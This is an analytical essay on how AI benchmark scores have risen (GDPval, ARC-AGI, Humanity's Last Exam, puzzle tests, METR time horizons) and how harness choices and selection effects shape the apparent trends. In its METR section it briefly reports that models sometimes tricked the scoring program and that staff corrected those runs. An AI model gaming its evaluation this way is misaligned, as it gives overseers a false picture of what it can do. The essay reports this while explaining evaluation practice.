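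Graders also disagree with one another. Two experts judging the same work agreed 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. If there were no ties and every grader had the same chance of picking the better piece of work, 71% agreement would mean that each was right about 82% of the time, so a model whose work was always better would score only about 82%. Experts probably disagree mostly over close comparisons, so a much better model could score higher. But a score in the low 80s may be closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

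Patwardhan and colleagues found that OpenAI's frontier models had improved "roughly linearly" over time. They give win rates, not counting ties, of 12.5% for GPT-4o (released May 2024), 35.2% for o3 (April 2025) and 39.0% for GPT-5 (August 2025). A straight line from GPT-4o to GPT-5 gains 1.8 points a month and passes 3 points below o3's score, while an exponential through the same two models passes 6 points below it. With only three models, this is weak evidence in favour of the straight line.

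Later scores rose far faster than the paper's straight line. The best win-or-tie score in the paper was 47.6%, for Claude Opus 4.1, also from August 2025. At 1.8 points a month, the record would have reached 60% in March 2026, but GPT-5.4 scored about 83% that month. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) had already reported in February that GPT-5.2 was on a par with the experts. Mollick therefore had good reason to replace the straight line with something steeper.

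His exponential has a doubling time of 237 days and fits its five points closely, as the critic acknowledges. It gives 87% for 5 March 2026, passes 100% on about 21 April, and is above 160% by October. A model can't win or tie more than 100% of its comparisons, so the exponential can be ruled out without any later scores.

Patwardhan and colleagues say that the test has no upper limit, because OpenAI could compare new models with stronger opponents than the original human experts. That would keep the test useful but start a new scale, because a 60% win rate against last year's best model can't be compared directly with an 83% win rate against a human.

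The critic also sees signs of a slowdown in the data, because the 12-point gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 was the smallest between successive models. Gains per model are misleading when releases are unevenly spaced. These two models came out three months apart, so scores were still rising by 4 points a month, more than twice as fast as in the paper's data. But scores had risen by almost 6 points a month before that, from 47.6% in August to about 71% for GPT-5.2 in December. Growth was slow, then fast, then slower, as on an S-curve, so the critic's conclusion holds despite the poor comparison.

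The setup also affects these scores. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's score by 5 points by telling it to check its files thoroughly, convert them to images and look at the result. Before that, more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. This gain required no change to the model, yet it is a sizeable share of the 12-point gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

### Pencil Puzzle Bench

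Mollick's puzzle chart has only seven models. Four of them, spread over several years, scored below 10%. Scores then rose within a single month with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and rose by a smaller amount a quarter later with GPT-5.4. The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, seems to have been left out of the fit, perhaps because it scored zero and an exponential curve can't start at zero. The fitted curve doubles about every three months, so it would also pass 100% in April 2026.

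Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model thinks before it answers, accounts for part of the leap. At medium effort, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 solved 6.0%, 7.7% and 9.3% of the puzzles in a single attempt, which are almost equal steps. GPT-5.2 solved 27.0% at the highest setting, but Waugh tested GPT-5.1 only at medium effort. A chart of each model's best score therefore shows a rise of 19 points from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, while the rise at equal effort is less than 2. GPT-5.1 might also have scored much higher at a higher setting, which would make the leap smaller than it appears.

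Effort can't explain all of the gains in puzzle scores. With extended thinking on for both, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 6.0% of the 300 puzzles and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 27.3%. The shape of the puzzle curve therefore depends on which company's models and which settings we follow.

Some of the points are also less certain than they look. At the highest effort, 35% of GPT-5.2's requests failed before it answered, apparently because the server cut them off after a few hours. Waugh counts these as unsolved. If GPT-5.2 had done as well on them as on the rest, it would have scored about 42% instead of 27%, although the puzzles that took longest were probably harder than average.

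When models could check their work over many turns, most of them attempted 30 puzzles from four of the 20 varieties, so each puzzle is worth more than 3 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 30.0% at its default setting and 23.3% at maximum effort, a difference of two puzzles. The top three models also attempted a further set that covered all 20 varieties, so their scores are not strictly comparable with the others. Waugh ran each test once and gives no margins of error.

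Higher spending partly explains the leaders' scores but predicts scores poorly overall, so the critic is only partly right to suspect that better scores come mostly from spending more. In the many-turn test, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a larger memory for text cost $169.27 per attempt and solved 23.3%, while Claude Opus 4.6 cost $10.89 and solved 30.0%. Approximate Labs, the company behind the benchmark, puts the average at about $1.66 per attempt and says that the cost per solved puzzle varies about 67,000-fold between models, differences that a chart of scores against dates doesn't show.

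### ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI has the steepest curves in the debate, though it is not on Mollick's charts. Its puzzles are meant to be easy for people. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who took the private version of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. At least two members of the public solved each task in ARC-AGI-2, although that doesn't mean a typical person would solve them all.

Progress on ARC-AGI-1 came in steps. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, announced a record of 39% in June 2024, and a team called MindsAI passed 40% in July. OpenAI's o3-preview scored nearly 80% in December. The Decoder reported that this was still the highest score eight months later, after GPT-5 came out in August 2025.

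Progress may have continued during those eight months. o3-preview cost much more to run than its competitors, so cheaper models could improve a great deal without setting a record. A chart of the best score at a fixed price might have shown a steady rise. Teams in ARC Prize's competition also work under strict limits on computing power, so MindsAI's result and o3-preview's differ in both the kind of system and the budget.

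ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task. A line connects each model's results at different levels of reasoning effort, and these lines typically flatten as thinking time increases. A company can therefore get a higher score from a given model by spending more, but each further point tends to cost more than the last.

ARC-AGI-2 scores rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 84.6% in February 2026. That is nearly five doublings in nine months, or one every eight weeks. At that rate the score would have passed 100% about two weeks later. Two scores aren't enough to determine the shape of the curve between them, but growth this fast had to end almost at once because scores can't exceed 100%. The 84.6% came from Gemini's Deep Think. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that Deep Think had scored below 50% on Humanity's Last Exam a week earlier.

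ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, and a model's score depends partly on how few actions it needs. The record depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and determines what the model retains between steps. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories, using features built by the model's developer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both. The costs below are for a whole run, to the nearest thousand dollars.

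| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

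Changing the effort setting moves the score by as much as 45 points with the Standard harness but by about 3 with the Provider Adapter, whose lowest score is far above the best Standard one. The best Standard run was also the cheapest of the Standard runs, probably because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer steps.

OpenAI had already objected to the Standard harness over an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored only 7.8% in it. The Decoder explains that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI argues that no benchmark measures a model apart from the setup around it, and that customers use its models with these features switched on. ARC Prize replies that only a shared setup allows fair comparisons between companies.

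Special setups can make a model look more capable than it is. The Decoder reports that in an experiment with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game it had a hand-made harness for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Most of the intelligence in the first result came from the people who built the harness. This concern applies less to the Provider Adapter, which offers general features for managing memory and worked on games that ARC Prize does not publish.

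Either harness could produce a fair trend if every model on the chart used it. In the Standard harness, every frontier model scored below 1% when the test launched in March 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. A chart that combined Sol's Standard score with Astra's score from the other harness would rise from 7.8% to 99.9%, and 37 points of that rise would come from the change of harness.

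### Do the curves share a shape or a rate?

The first version of Mollick's claim, that progress on each test is exponential, is wrong for these scores. Two of his four exponential curves were projected to pass 100% in April 2026, the GPQA curve had already passed it, and the curve for Humanity's Last Exam doesn't fit clearly better than a straight line. Mollick has a reasonable defence, since he once said that he technically meant logistic growth. His description of rapid gains until scores near the maximum fits most of the charts, but tests can share that shape without having anything else in common.

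The evidence is weaker for the second version, that they also share a rate. Because scores have a maximum, it's fairer to compare how fast the odds of success grew. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 4% to 38% in 17 months, so the odds doubled about every 4.4 months. On GDPval they doubled every 2.9 months between August 2025 and March 2026, and on ARC-AGI-2 every 1.2 months. These figures are rough because they are based on first and last scores, but better data would be unlikely to close a gap this wide. For example, ending the Humanity's Last Exam series with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 44.4% in February lowers the doubling time only to 3.8 months.

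Only the third version, that the scores rise together because of a common cause, remains possible, and only because these curves can't test it. A single ability growing at a steady rate could still raise the odds of success three or four times as fast on one test as on another if the first test had a higher discrimination, meaning that the odds of success on it depend more strongly on ability.

The table gives the shape that fits each test best. "Confidence" is how certain that shape is, given the number of data points and how comparable they are.

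| Test | Span | Points | Best-fitting shape | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | About 12% to 94% by March 2026, then 96.3% by September | More than 8 | S-curve, now near its top | High |
| Humanity's Last Exam | About 4% to 38%, October 2024 to March 2026 | 9 | Straight line or the lower half of an S-curve | Low |
| GDPval | GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, ending at about 83% in March 2026 | 5 | S-curve, past its steepest part | Medium |
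| Pencil Puzzle Bench | GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4, from 0% to more than 50% | 7 | Long flat stretch, then a leap | Low, because effort settings differ |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 39% to nearly 80%, June to December 2024 | 3 | Steps | Low |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% to 84.6%, May 2025 to February 2026 | 2 | Unknown, but too steep to continue | Very low |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Below 1% to 62.7%, March to September 2026 | 3 | Steep rise of unknown shape | Very low |

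## How could the choice of tests and models make the curves look alike?

A chart of AI progress shows only the tests that someone built, the models that someone ran on them and the results that someone chose to plot. Each of these choices can produce a selection effect, which is a pattern that comes from how people chose the data rather than from what they measured. Several selection effects make charts more likely to show a low start, a steep climb and an end near the top, so fields that improve at very different speeds could look as if they shared a trend.

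### Tests built to defeat current models

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam filtered its questions automatically, as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes. Each submitted question first went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and questions without an image also went to two more OpenAI models. A short-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed.

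Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts and produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Human reviewers cut these to 6,000 candidates and finally to the 2,500 public questions. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, so contributors had good reason to look for things that models could not do.

The organisers acknowledge that the low first scores are partly a result of this design. Filtering can also make a later model look better than an earlier one when it isn't. Suppose that models A and B each answer 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, with 200 in common. If the organisers keep only the 600 questions that A gets wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 33%. If B came out a year after A, a chart would show a 33-point gain in a year, even though the two models did equally well on the full set.

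The leap is smaller if the filter uses several models from different companies, because fewer questions are then left that only a new model can answer. Early results suggest the effect was small for Humanity's Last Exam. DeepSeek's R1 was not part of the filter, yet it scored 8.5% on the questions without images, about the same as o1's 8.0% on the whole exam. Claude 4 Sonnet, which came out after the exam, scored only 7.8%. The filter can therefore explain why scores started so low, but it probably explains little of the rise to GPT-5's 25.3%.

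In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) directly measured the effects of filtering. They used 18 language models and four existing tests, including MNLI, in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representation of the questions, removed the questions that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process until few easy questions remained.

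Before filtering, the models scored between 60% and 91% on MNLI. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and random guessing would score 33%. The filter removed most of the difference between the weakest model and the best. On a chart that starts with such a test, the older models form a flat line near the bottom, however much they had improved on one another. Any later progress then looks like a sudden rise, which is easy to mistake for the start of an exponential.

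On the filtered tests, models also did especially badly if they shared a base model with the filter, and the ranking of models changed with the choice of filter. The filter kept a disproportionate share of questions on which human annotators disagreed. Phang and colleagues found similar but weaker evidence in two tests for which people had written questions to defeat a particular model, which is closer to the method used for Humanity's Last Exam. That exam's organisers also filtered more gently, keeping questions that the models sometimes answered correctly on a second attempt.

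Test makers often have a good reason to filter their questions. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems meant to assist scientists, drops every multiple-choice question that both GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet answer correctly, to remove those a system could answer from memory without analysing any data. This filtering makes the benchmark a better test of research skills, but it also lowers the scores of the models available when the benchmark was built.

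### Tests retired near the top

Test selection also removes the flat stretch at the end of the curve. When OpenAI switched from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro, scores on the old test were rising by only about a point a month, while scores on the new one were still low enough to climb steeply. A plot of the coding scores that developers currently report will therefore leave out the old test's slow stretch and show the new test's fast one instead.

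The same thing has happened to older tests of knowledge and mathematics. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, or MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Developers of frontier models now prefer GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and the newer versions of ARC-AGI. A developer may leave out a test because it is saturated, but also because it is expensive or the result would look bad.

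GPQA Diamond may be the next test that developers stop reporting. *Mapping IQ, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE* quotes a June 2026 document in which Anthropic called the test saturated and said it planned to stop reporting new scores. If other developers do the same, future charts will show the scores rising but little of how they level off.

Retiring a saturated test is sensible, and Akhtar and colleagues recommend that test makers decide in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark. But the tests in current use will then always include many on which scores are midway through their rise. Someone who looks at these tests every year will see rapid progress, even if the underlying rate has fallen, as long as test makers keep finding tasks of the right difficulty.

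### Tests that suit the training

Epoch AI describes classic reasoning benchmarks as sets of text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that expert humans can do within several hours. Test makers like these tasks because they are cheap to run. They can run thousands of questions overnight and have a program mark the answers.

Developers can also train models on tasks that a program can score. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. This works best when the checker is fast, cheap and reliable. A program that marks mathematics answers or runs software tests can score a benchmark or provide rewards in training. Benchmarks are therefore most common in the fields where this kind of training is easiest.

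METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which applied the time-horizon method to tests from several fields, raises the problem of test selection in its own data. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real tasks in the same field, because benchmark tasks cost little to run and grade, which makes it easier for developers to raise scores with reinforcement learning. It also thinks it plausible that people build benchmarks for fields that are about to see progress. A test is of little use to researchers if every model will score zero on it for the next five years. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that its benchmarks mostly do not cover.

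Once a test becomes prominent, developers have another reason to improve their scores on it. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) uses the word "benchmaxxing" for putting high scores ahead of the abilities the tests are supposed to measure. It also suggests that scores could rise together simply because companies want every new model to improve across the board and so buy training data for one field after another. Each field would then improve for its own reasons, even though scores in all of them rose at the same time.

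It is hard to show how much of a particular rise comes from this. The University of Sydney article describes developers as cramming for Humanity's Last Exam, but its main evidence is the rise in scores, which real progress would also produce. The exam's organisers kept a private set of questions to help detect the problem. If a model did much better on the public questions than on equally hard private ones, it would probably have learned the public ones. Without such a gap, the model could still have trained on thousands of similar questions, which would raise both scores.

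Training on similar questions can also produce real ability, just as a student who prepares for a chemistry exam by solving many problems usually learns some chemistry. But the student's score would be a poor guide to how well they know history, and scores from the fields that developers target are similarly a poor guide to how well models do in the fields developers neglect.

Two findings suggest that these effects may be limited. Akhtar and colleagues counted how often benchmarks appeared in developers' technical reports and found almost no correlation with saturation (0.05). They also found no meaningful difference in saturation between multiple-choice and free-response tests. Neither result is conclusive, because most of the tests in their sample were already prominent, and free responses can still be easy to grade, as when a program runs code that a model has written.

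GDPval is a better counterexample, because professionals write its tasks privately and people judge the results, yet scores on it rose quickly. Models have also improved on an Epoch AI test based on puzzles from an undisclosed game, which developers seem unlikely to have trained their models on. Progress therefore extends beyond the tasks that developers train for, although one game is little evidence of how far.

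### Which models appear on the chart

Many trend lines include only the models that set a record. METR, for example, fits its trends to models whose time horizon exceeds that of every earlier model. This makes sense for measuring what the best available AI can do, but it also favors models that scored well by luck.

Suppose that all models have the same true score, and that chance typically moves a measured score by 3 points in either direction. If companies release two models in the first year, the higher of the two measured scores will be 1.7 points above the true score on average. If they release ten more in the second year, the highest of the twelve will be 4.9 points above it on average. The record will have risen by about 3 points even though the models haven't improved. This effect hardly matters when scores are climbing by 30 points a year, but it could hide a slowdown near the maximum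 score.

The timing of releases can distort an apparent rate much more. For example, a company's best internal model might improve by exactly 1 point a month, while the company releases models only in January 2023 and in January, April, July and October 2024. Its best public model is the January 2023 one at the end of 2023 and the October 2024 one at the end of 2024. The public record has risen by 21 points in twelve months, although the company's technology improved by only 12. This error comes from comparing the best available models at year-end, and plotting each score at its release date avoids it.

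Frequent releases also affect a fitted curve. If a chart has two models from 2023 and twenty from 2025, the fit will depend mostly on the 2025 models. If progress has recently sped up or slowed down, the recent rate can then look like the rate for the whole period.

Missing models can cause a similar problem. METR estimated progress on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from two sets of results. One set gave a steeper trend, probably because it lacked models from early 2024. On the coding test LiveCodeBench, the earliest model was Claude 3 Haiku, and METR thinks the larger Claude 3 Opus would plausibly have done much better. Leaving out a strong early model lowers the start of the trend line and makes progress look faster.

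According to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI's staff prioritize testing frontier models, so their results for smaller models are less complete. The index should therefore track the leading models better than it tracks how quickly cheap ones catch up. The choice of models matters even more on Mollick's charts, which label certain "Key Models", because three of the four charts show nine models or fewer.

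### Which trends people publish

Analysts also choose between methods, and they are more likely to write a blog post about a neat trend than a messy one. If 20 analysts each measure AI progress in a different way, and each has an independent 5% chance of finding a neat line by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will find one. Readers who see only that result won't know about the attempts that failed.

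Failed attempts usually go unpublished, but METR published the rule it used to exclude tests from its main analysis. It left out a test if, for more than half of the models, doubling the time a task takes a human raised the odds of failure by less than 28%. This removed Video-MME, where the length of a video has little effect on how hard the questions are. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

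The rule is reasonable, because a time horizon means little if longer tasks are hardly more difficult. METR also dropped a few individual results for this reason, and found that the link between length and difficulty weakened on GPQA Diamond as the test became saturated. But the rule limits the published trends to tests that fit the method. They can show how time horizons grow on those tests, but not how many fields have a meaningful time horizon.

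Studies of saturation also have to choose which benchmarks to include. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 developer reports but kept only those that appeared in at least five. They also required an up-to-date leaderboard with several models, which ruled out BIG-Bench, a well-known collection of tasks. A test that developers tried once and then abandoned because no model made progress on it would be unlikely to meet either condition.

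### An example with 100 fields

A simple calculation shows how strongly such choices can distort the results. Suppose there are 100 fields, each with one test, and the best score on every test starts at 10%. The log-odds of that score rise steadily in every field, but at different speeds. Analysts chart a test only if its best score passes 50% within two years.

Going from 10% to 50% raises the log-odds by about 2.2, so a field must gain at least 1.1 a year to make that rise within two years and get a chart. The numbers of fields in the table are invented, on the assumption that slow progress is common and fast progress is rare.

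| Log-odds gained per year | Number of fields | Score after two years | Odds of success double every | Gets a chart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40 | 17% | 28 months | No |
| 0.6 | 25 | 27% | 14 months | No |
| 0.9 | 15 | 40% | 9.2 months | No |
| 1.2 | 10 | 55% | 6.9 months | Yes |
| 1.5 | 6 | 69% | 5.5 months | Yes |
| 1.8 | 3 | 80% | 4.6 months | Yes |
| 2.4 | 1 | 93% | 3.5 months | Yes |

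The charts make AI's rate of improvement look more uniform than it is, because they cover only 20 of the 100 fields. In 16 of those 20, the odds of success double every five and a half to seven months. Across all 100, the fastest field improves eight times as fast as the slowest. The log-odds of success also rise about twice as fast in the charted fields, by an average of 1.44 a year compared with 0.69 across all the fields.

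When fast fields are rare, most fields that pass the cut-off only just pass it, so their speeds are similar. If all speeds were equally common, the cut-off would still remove the slow fields, but the speeds of the remaining ones would be more spread out.

A gain of 1.1 a year doubles the odds every 7.6 months. The real doubling times for Humanity's Last Exam, GDPval and ARC-AGI-2 were between 1.2 and 4.4 months, so all three would easily have qualified for a chart. Selection could therefore explain why slow tests are missing from the debate. But these three rates still differ almost fourfold, so there is no close agreement for selection to explain.

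### What selection cannot explain

The best reply to these criticisms comes from results that did not exist when people chose the test. If an analyst tried many tests and published the one that happened to give the neatest line, the next models should scatter much more widely, because the luck that made the old points line up would not affect new ones. If new models keep landing close to the line on a fixed set of tasks, the line must reflect something more than the original choice of test. Epoch AI has compared fitted curves by how well they predict later results, which is the right kind of check.

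This reply works well against the selection of methods and past tests, but less well against the other effects. Developers can train towards a fixed set of tasks, which might keep the trend going. An analyst who adds only record-setting models will never add a point below the previous record. And if a trend on software tasks holds for years, that is good evidence about those tasks, but it adds no data on the missing fields.

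Defenders can also point out that some tests are older than the claims about a shared trend. GPQA dates from 2023, before METR published its graph of task lengths, so its makers could not have designed it to match that graph. They also selected its questions differently from the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam. According to *Mapping IQ, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, HLE*, GPQA's makers chose the questions for the Diamond set by whether human experts answered them correctly.

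However, the age of a test shows only that its makers did not know the trend. Mollick chose GPQA for his charts in 2026, when everyone could see how far its scores had risen. Someone could have picked another test from 2023 on which models had hardly improved. To rule out such selection, a forecaster would have to name the tests before the results came in and then report the results of all of them.

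Wider surveys also help, because they can find fields where progress is slow. METR's comparison across fields, for example, includes self-driving, where progress was much slower than in mathematics or software. But the comparison doesn't show how common slow fields are.

### What an unbiased sample would require

An unbiased sample has to start from a list of tasks that nobody drew up with AI in mind. One possibility is a survey of what people do at work, with each task weighted by the hours they spend on it. Researchers would then draw tasks at random, including tasks from nursing and management, and could not replace one because it was awkward to grade. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* similarly expresses the most doubt about benchmarks that lack a principled reason for their choice of tasks, and less about measures that estimate a real-world quantity directly.

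Many of these tasks would need human judges. Epoch AI suggests using systems in which people already judge one another's work, such as the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human contestants' solutions. Conferences, law reviews and short-story contests could do something similar. Epoch accepts that tests outside the usual recipe take more time and money, which is largely why they are rare.

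The researchers would also have to settle on the questions, grading and analysis before seeing any model's results. They would run every major model under the same conditions, including older models and those that set no record, and publish the flat curves along with the steep ones. They would keep running each test after its scores levelled off, so that the charts showed the whole curve.

Even a perfectly random sample would contain many tasks that models already do almost every time and many that they never manage, and neither kind is much use for measuring how fast models are improving. Researchers need enough tasks of intermediate difficulty at every stage, so the sample has to be large and cover a very wide range of difficulty. Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests and regular updates, which would help. But one way they suggest updating tests is to collect new questions adversarially,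 and if test makers keep only the questions that current models get wrong, scores will start artificially low again after every update.

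## Do all fields show the same growth when measured by task length?

METR's suite covers only software work, but its tasks take people from one second to about 30 hours, giving it the wide range of difficulty that an unbiased sample would need. Task length is the best candidate for a scale on which all fields could share one exponential, because it has no maximum and uses the same unit in every field. In July 2025, METR compared fields on this scale and found exponential or faster growth wherever the measure worked, but the doubling times ranged from about 2 to 20 months.

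### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR needed some tasks easy enough for GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and others hard enough to challenge models that write complex programs. No single benchmark covered that range, so METR combined three, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. SWAA contains 66 single-step software tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds. HCAST has 97 tasks, mostly between a minute and a few hours long, in fields such as software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. RE-Bench adds seven AI research problems that take people at least eight hours.

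METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow ones than an ordinary average does. If two people take one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long instead of two and a half. For about 24 of the original 170 tasks, METR had no successful attempt and used an estimate.

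METR then connects the model to software that lets it use tools, adjusts this setup on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in the main set. Staff look for runs where the model tricked the scoring program and correct those results. METR doesn't use the model's own working time to calculate the horizon. Models usually finish several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for two hours.

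The last step is to fit a curve to the successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length for humans, h is the model's time horizon, and σ is the logistic formula, which turns log-odds into a chance of success. The logarithms are to base 2, so the slope β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. If a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the log-odds are zero and the chance of success is 50%. For a model with a one-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, roughly the average on METR's suite, the formula gives:

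| Task length for a person | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 77% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% | 14% |

The curve is shallow, so the horizon depends heavily on the success rate we require. This model's horizon is about 12 minutes at 80% and 18 seconds at 99%. METR reported that the best model on its original graph had a horizon of about an hour at 50% and about 15 minutes at 80%. Epoch AI extended that model's curve to 99% and got a horizon of less than a minute.

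METR does not think its tasks can measure a 99% horizon. In a later note for METR, one of the paper's main authors estimates that measuring it would take about 300 very different tasks at each length. Faulty tasks would also ruin the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could get above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

The curve averages over very different tasks. GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. This limits what we can infer from the curve about how models fail. Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that a model might have the same chance of failing in every minute of human work, and later concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points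 out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model's chance of success halves with every 15 minutes of task length on half of the tasks, and with every 4 hours on the other half. The model would complete 45% of one-hour tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks. The second hour would seem much safer than the first, even though the risk is constant within each task.

A horizon therefore depends on which tasks represent each length. *How to game the METR plot* counts only six tasks of two to four hours in the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most came from cybersecurity contests, and the model failed all six. The essay argues that a developer could lengthen a model's horizon by training it on such contests. If so, progress in one narrow field could change a number that many readers take as a measure of general software skill.

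### Nine benchmarks from other fields

To compare fields, METR chose nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many models and some information about how long the tasks take people. It ran almost no new tests. Where it had scores for individual tasks or difficulty levels, it estimated the horizon and slope that made those scores most likely. For multiple-choice tests, it also allowed for guessing.

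Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, and one number can't determine both a horizon and a slope, so METR assumed a slope of 0.6 for these and searched for the horizon at which the predicted average matched the real score. The example below shows how much the estimated horizon depends on that assumption, using an invented benchmark with equal numbers of tasks that take people 5, 20 and 80 minutes.

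| Overall score | Horizon if the slope is 0.6 | Horizon if the slope is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 95% | 16 hours | 4 hours |

The assumed slope hardly affects the horizon at a score of 60%, but at 95% it changes the horizon fourfold, and both estimates are far longer than the longest task. If the two scores came a year apart, the doubling time would be 2.5 months with the lower slope and 4.1 months with the higher one. METR found this error on the coding test LiveCodeBench, where the real slope is much steeper than 0.6, so assuming 0.6 made growth look too fast. The shortcut worked better on METR's own suite, where its results were usually within 25% of the full method's.

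The quality of the human times also varied:

- For GPQA Diamond, METR averaged the time estimates of two experts per question.
- For MATH, a set of competition problems, METR researcher Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right.
- For LiveCodeBench, he used the times that similar problems had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews: 8 minutes for an easy one, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one.
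- For AIME, which has 15 questions in 180 minutes, METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest.

Self-driving has no separate tasks to time, so METR used a different method. It took Tesla drivers' reports of how far their cars travel, on average, before a human has to take over, and converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If the risk of an intervention is constant, a car that averages 60 minutes between interventions has a 50% chance of driving 42 minutes without one.

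METR excluded Video-MME because longer videos were barely harder for models. Extrapolating from Gemini 1.5 Pro's results would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, although the longest videos last an hour. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding a link between length and difficulty, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, which lists the length of the relevant footage for each of its 3,000 questions. It found at most a very weak link there too. METR suspects that answering a question about a video takes about the same number of steps however long the video is.

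Price was no better than video length as a substitute for working time. On SWE-Lancer, a test built from freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did not have a significantly lower success rate on expensive jobs than on cheap ones, although expensive jobs should take longer. According to the METR author's note, the reason is still unclear. Forecasters therefore can't assume that every field, or even every programming benchmark, has a meaningful time horizon.

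### How similar are the growth rates?

On tests of software, mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes, and those horizons doubled every 2 to 6 months. METR concluded that its suite, with a horizon of about 100 minutes and a doubling time of about four months, was not an outlier. On tests of using a computer through its ordinary interface, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. Tesla's self-driving horizon doubled about every 20 months.

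METR describes these results as pointing towards a similar trend. The results agree on the shape of growth, since METR found no field where it was clearly slower than exponential. But small differences in doubling time soon lead to very large differences in growth.

| Doubling time | Where METR found it | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Fastest of the software, mathematics and science tests | 64 times | About a billion times |
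| 4 months | METR's own suite since 2024 | 8 times | About 33,000 times |
| 6 months | Slowest of the software, mathematics and science tests | 4 times | About 1,000 times |
| 20 months | Tesla's self-driving | 1.5 times | 8 times |

Some of the spread between 2 and 6 months is probably error. METR calls any single benchmark's result fairly noisy, and a wrong slope alone changed the doubling time from 4.1 to 2.5 months in the example above. The tests also cover different years, because METR calculates each doubling time over the period when models were progressing through that test's range of task lengths. If every field sped up in 2024, a test that models progressed through that year would show faster growth than one they progressed through earlier.

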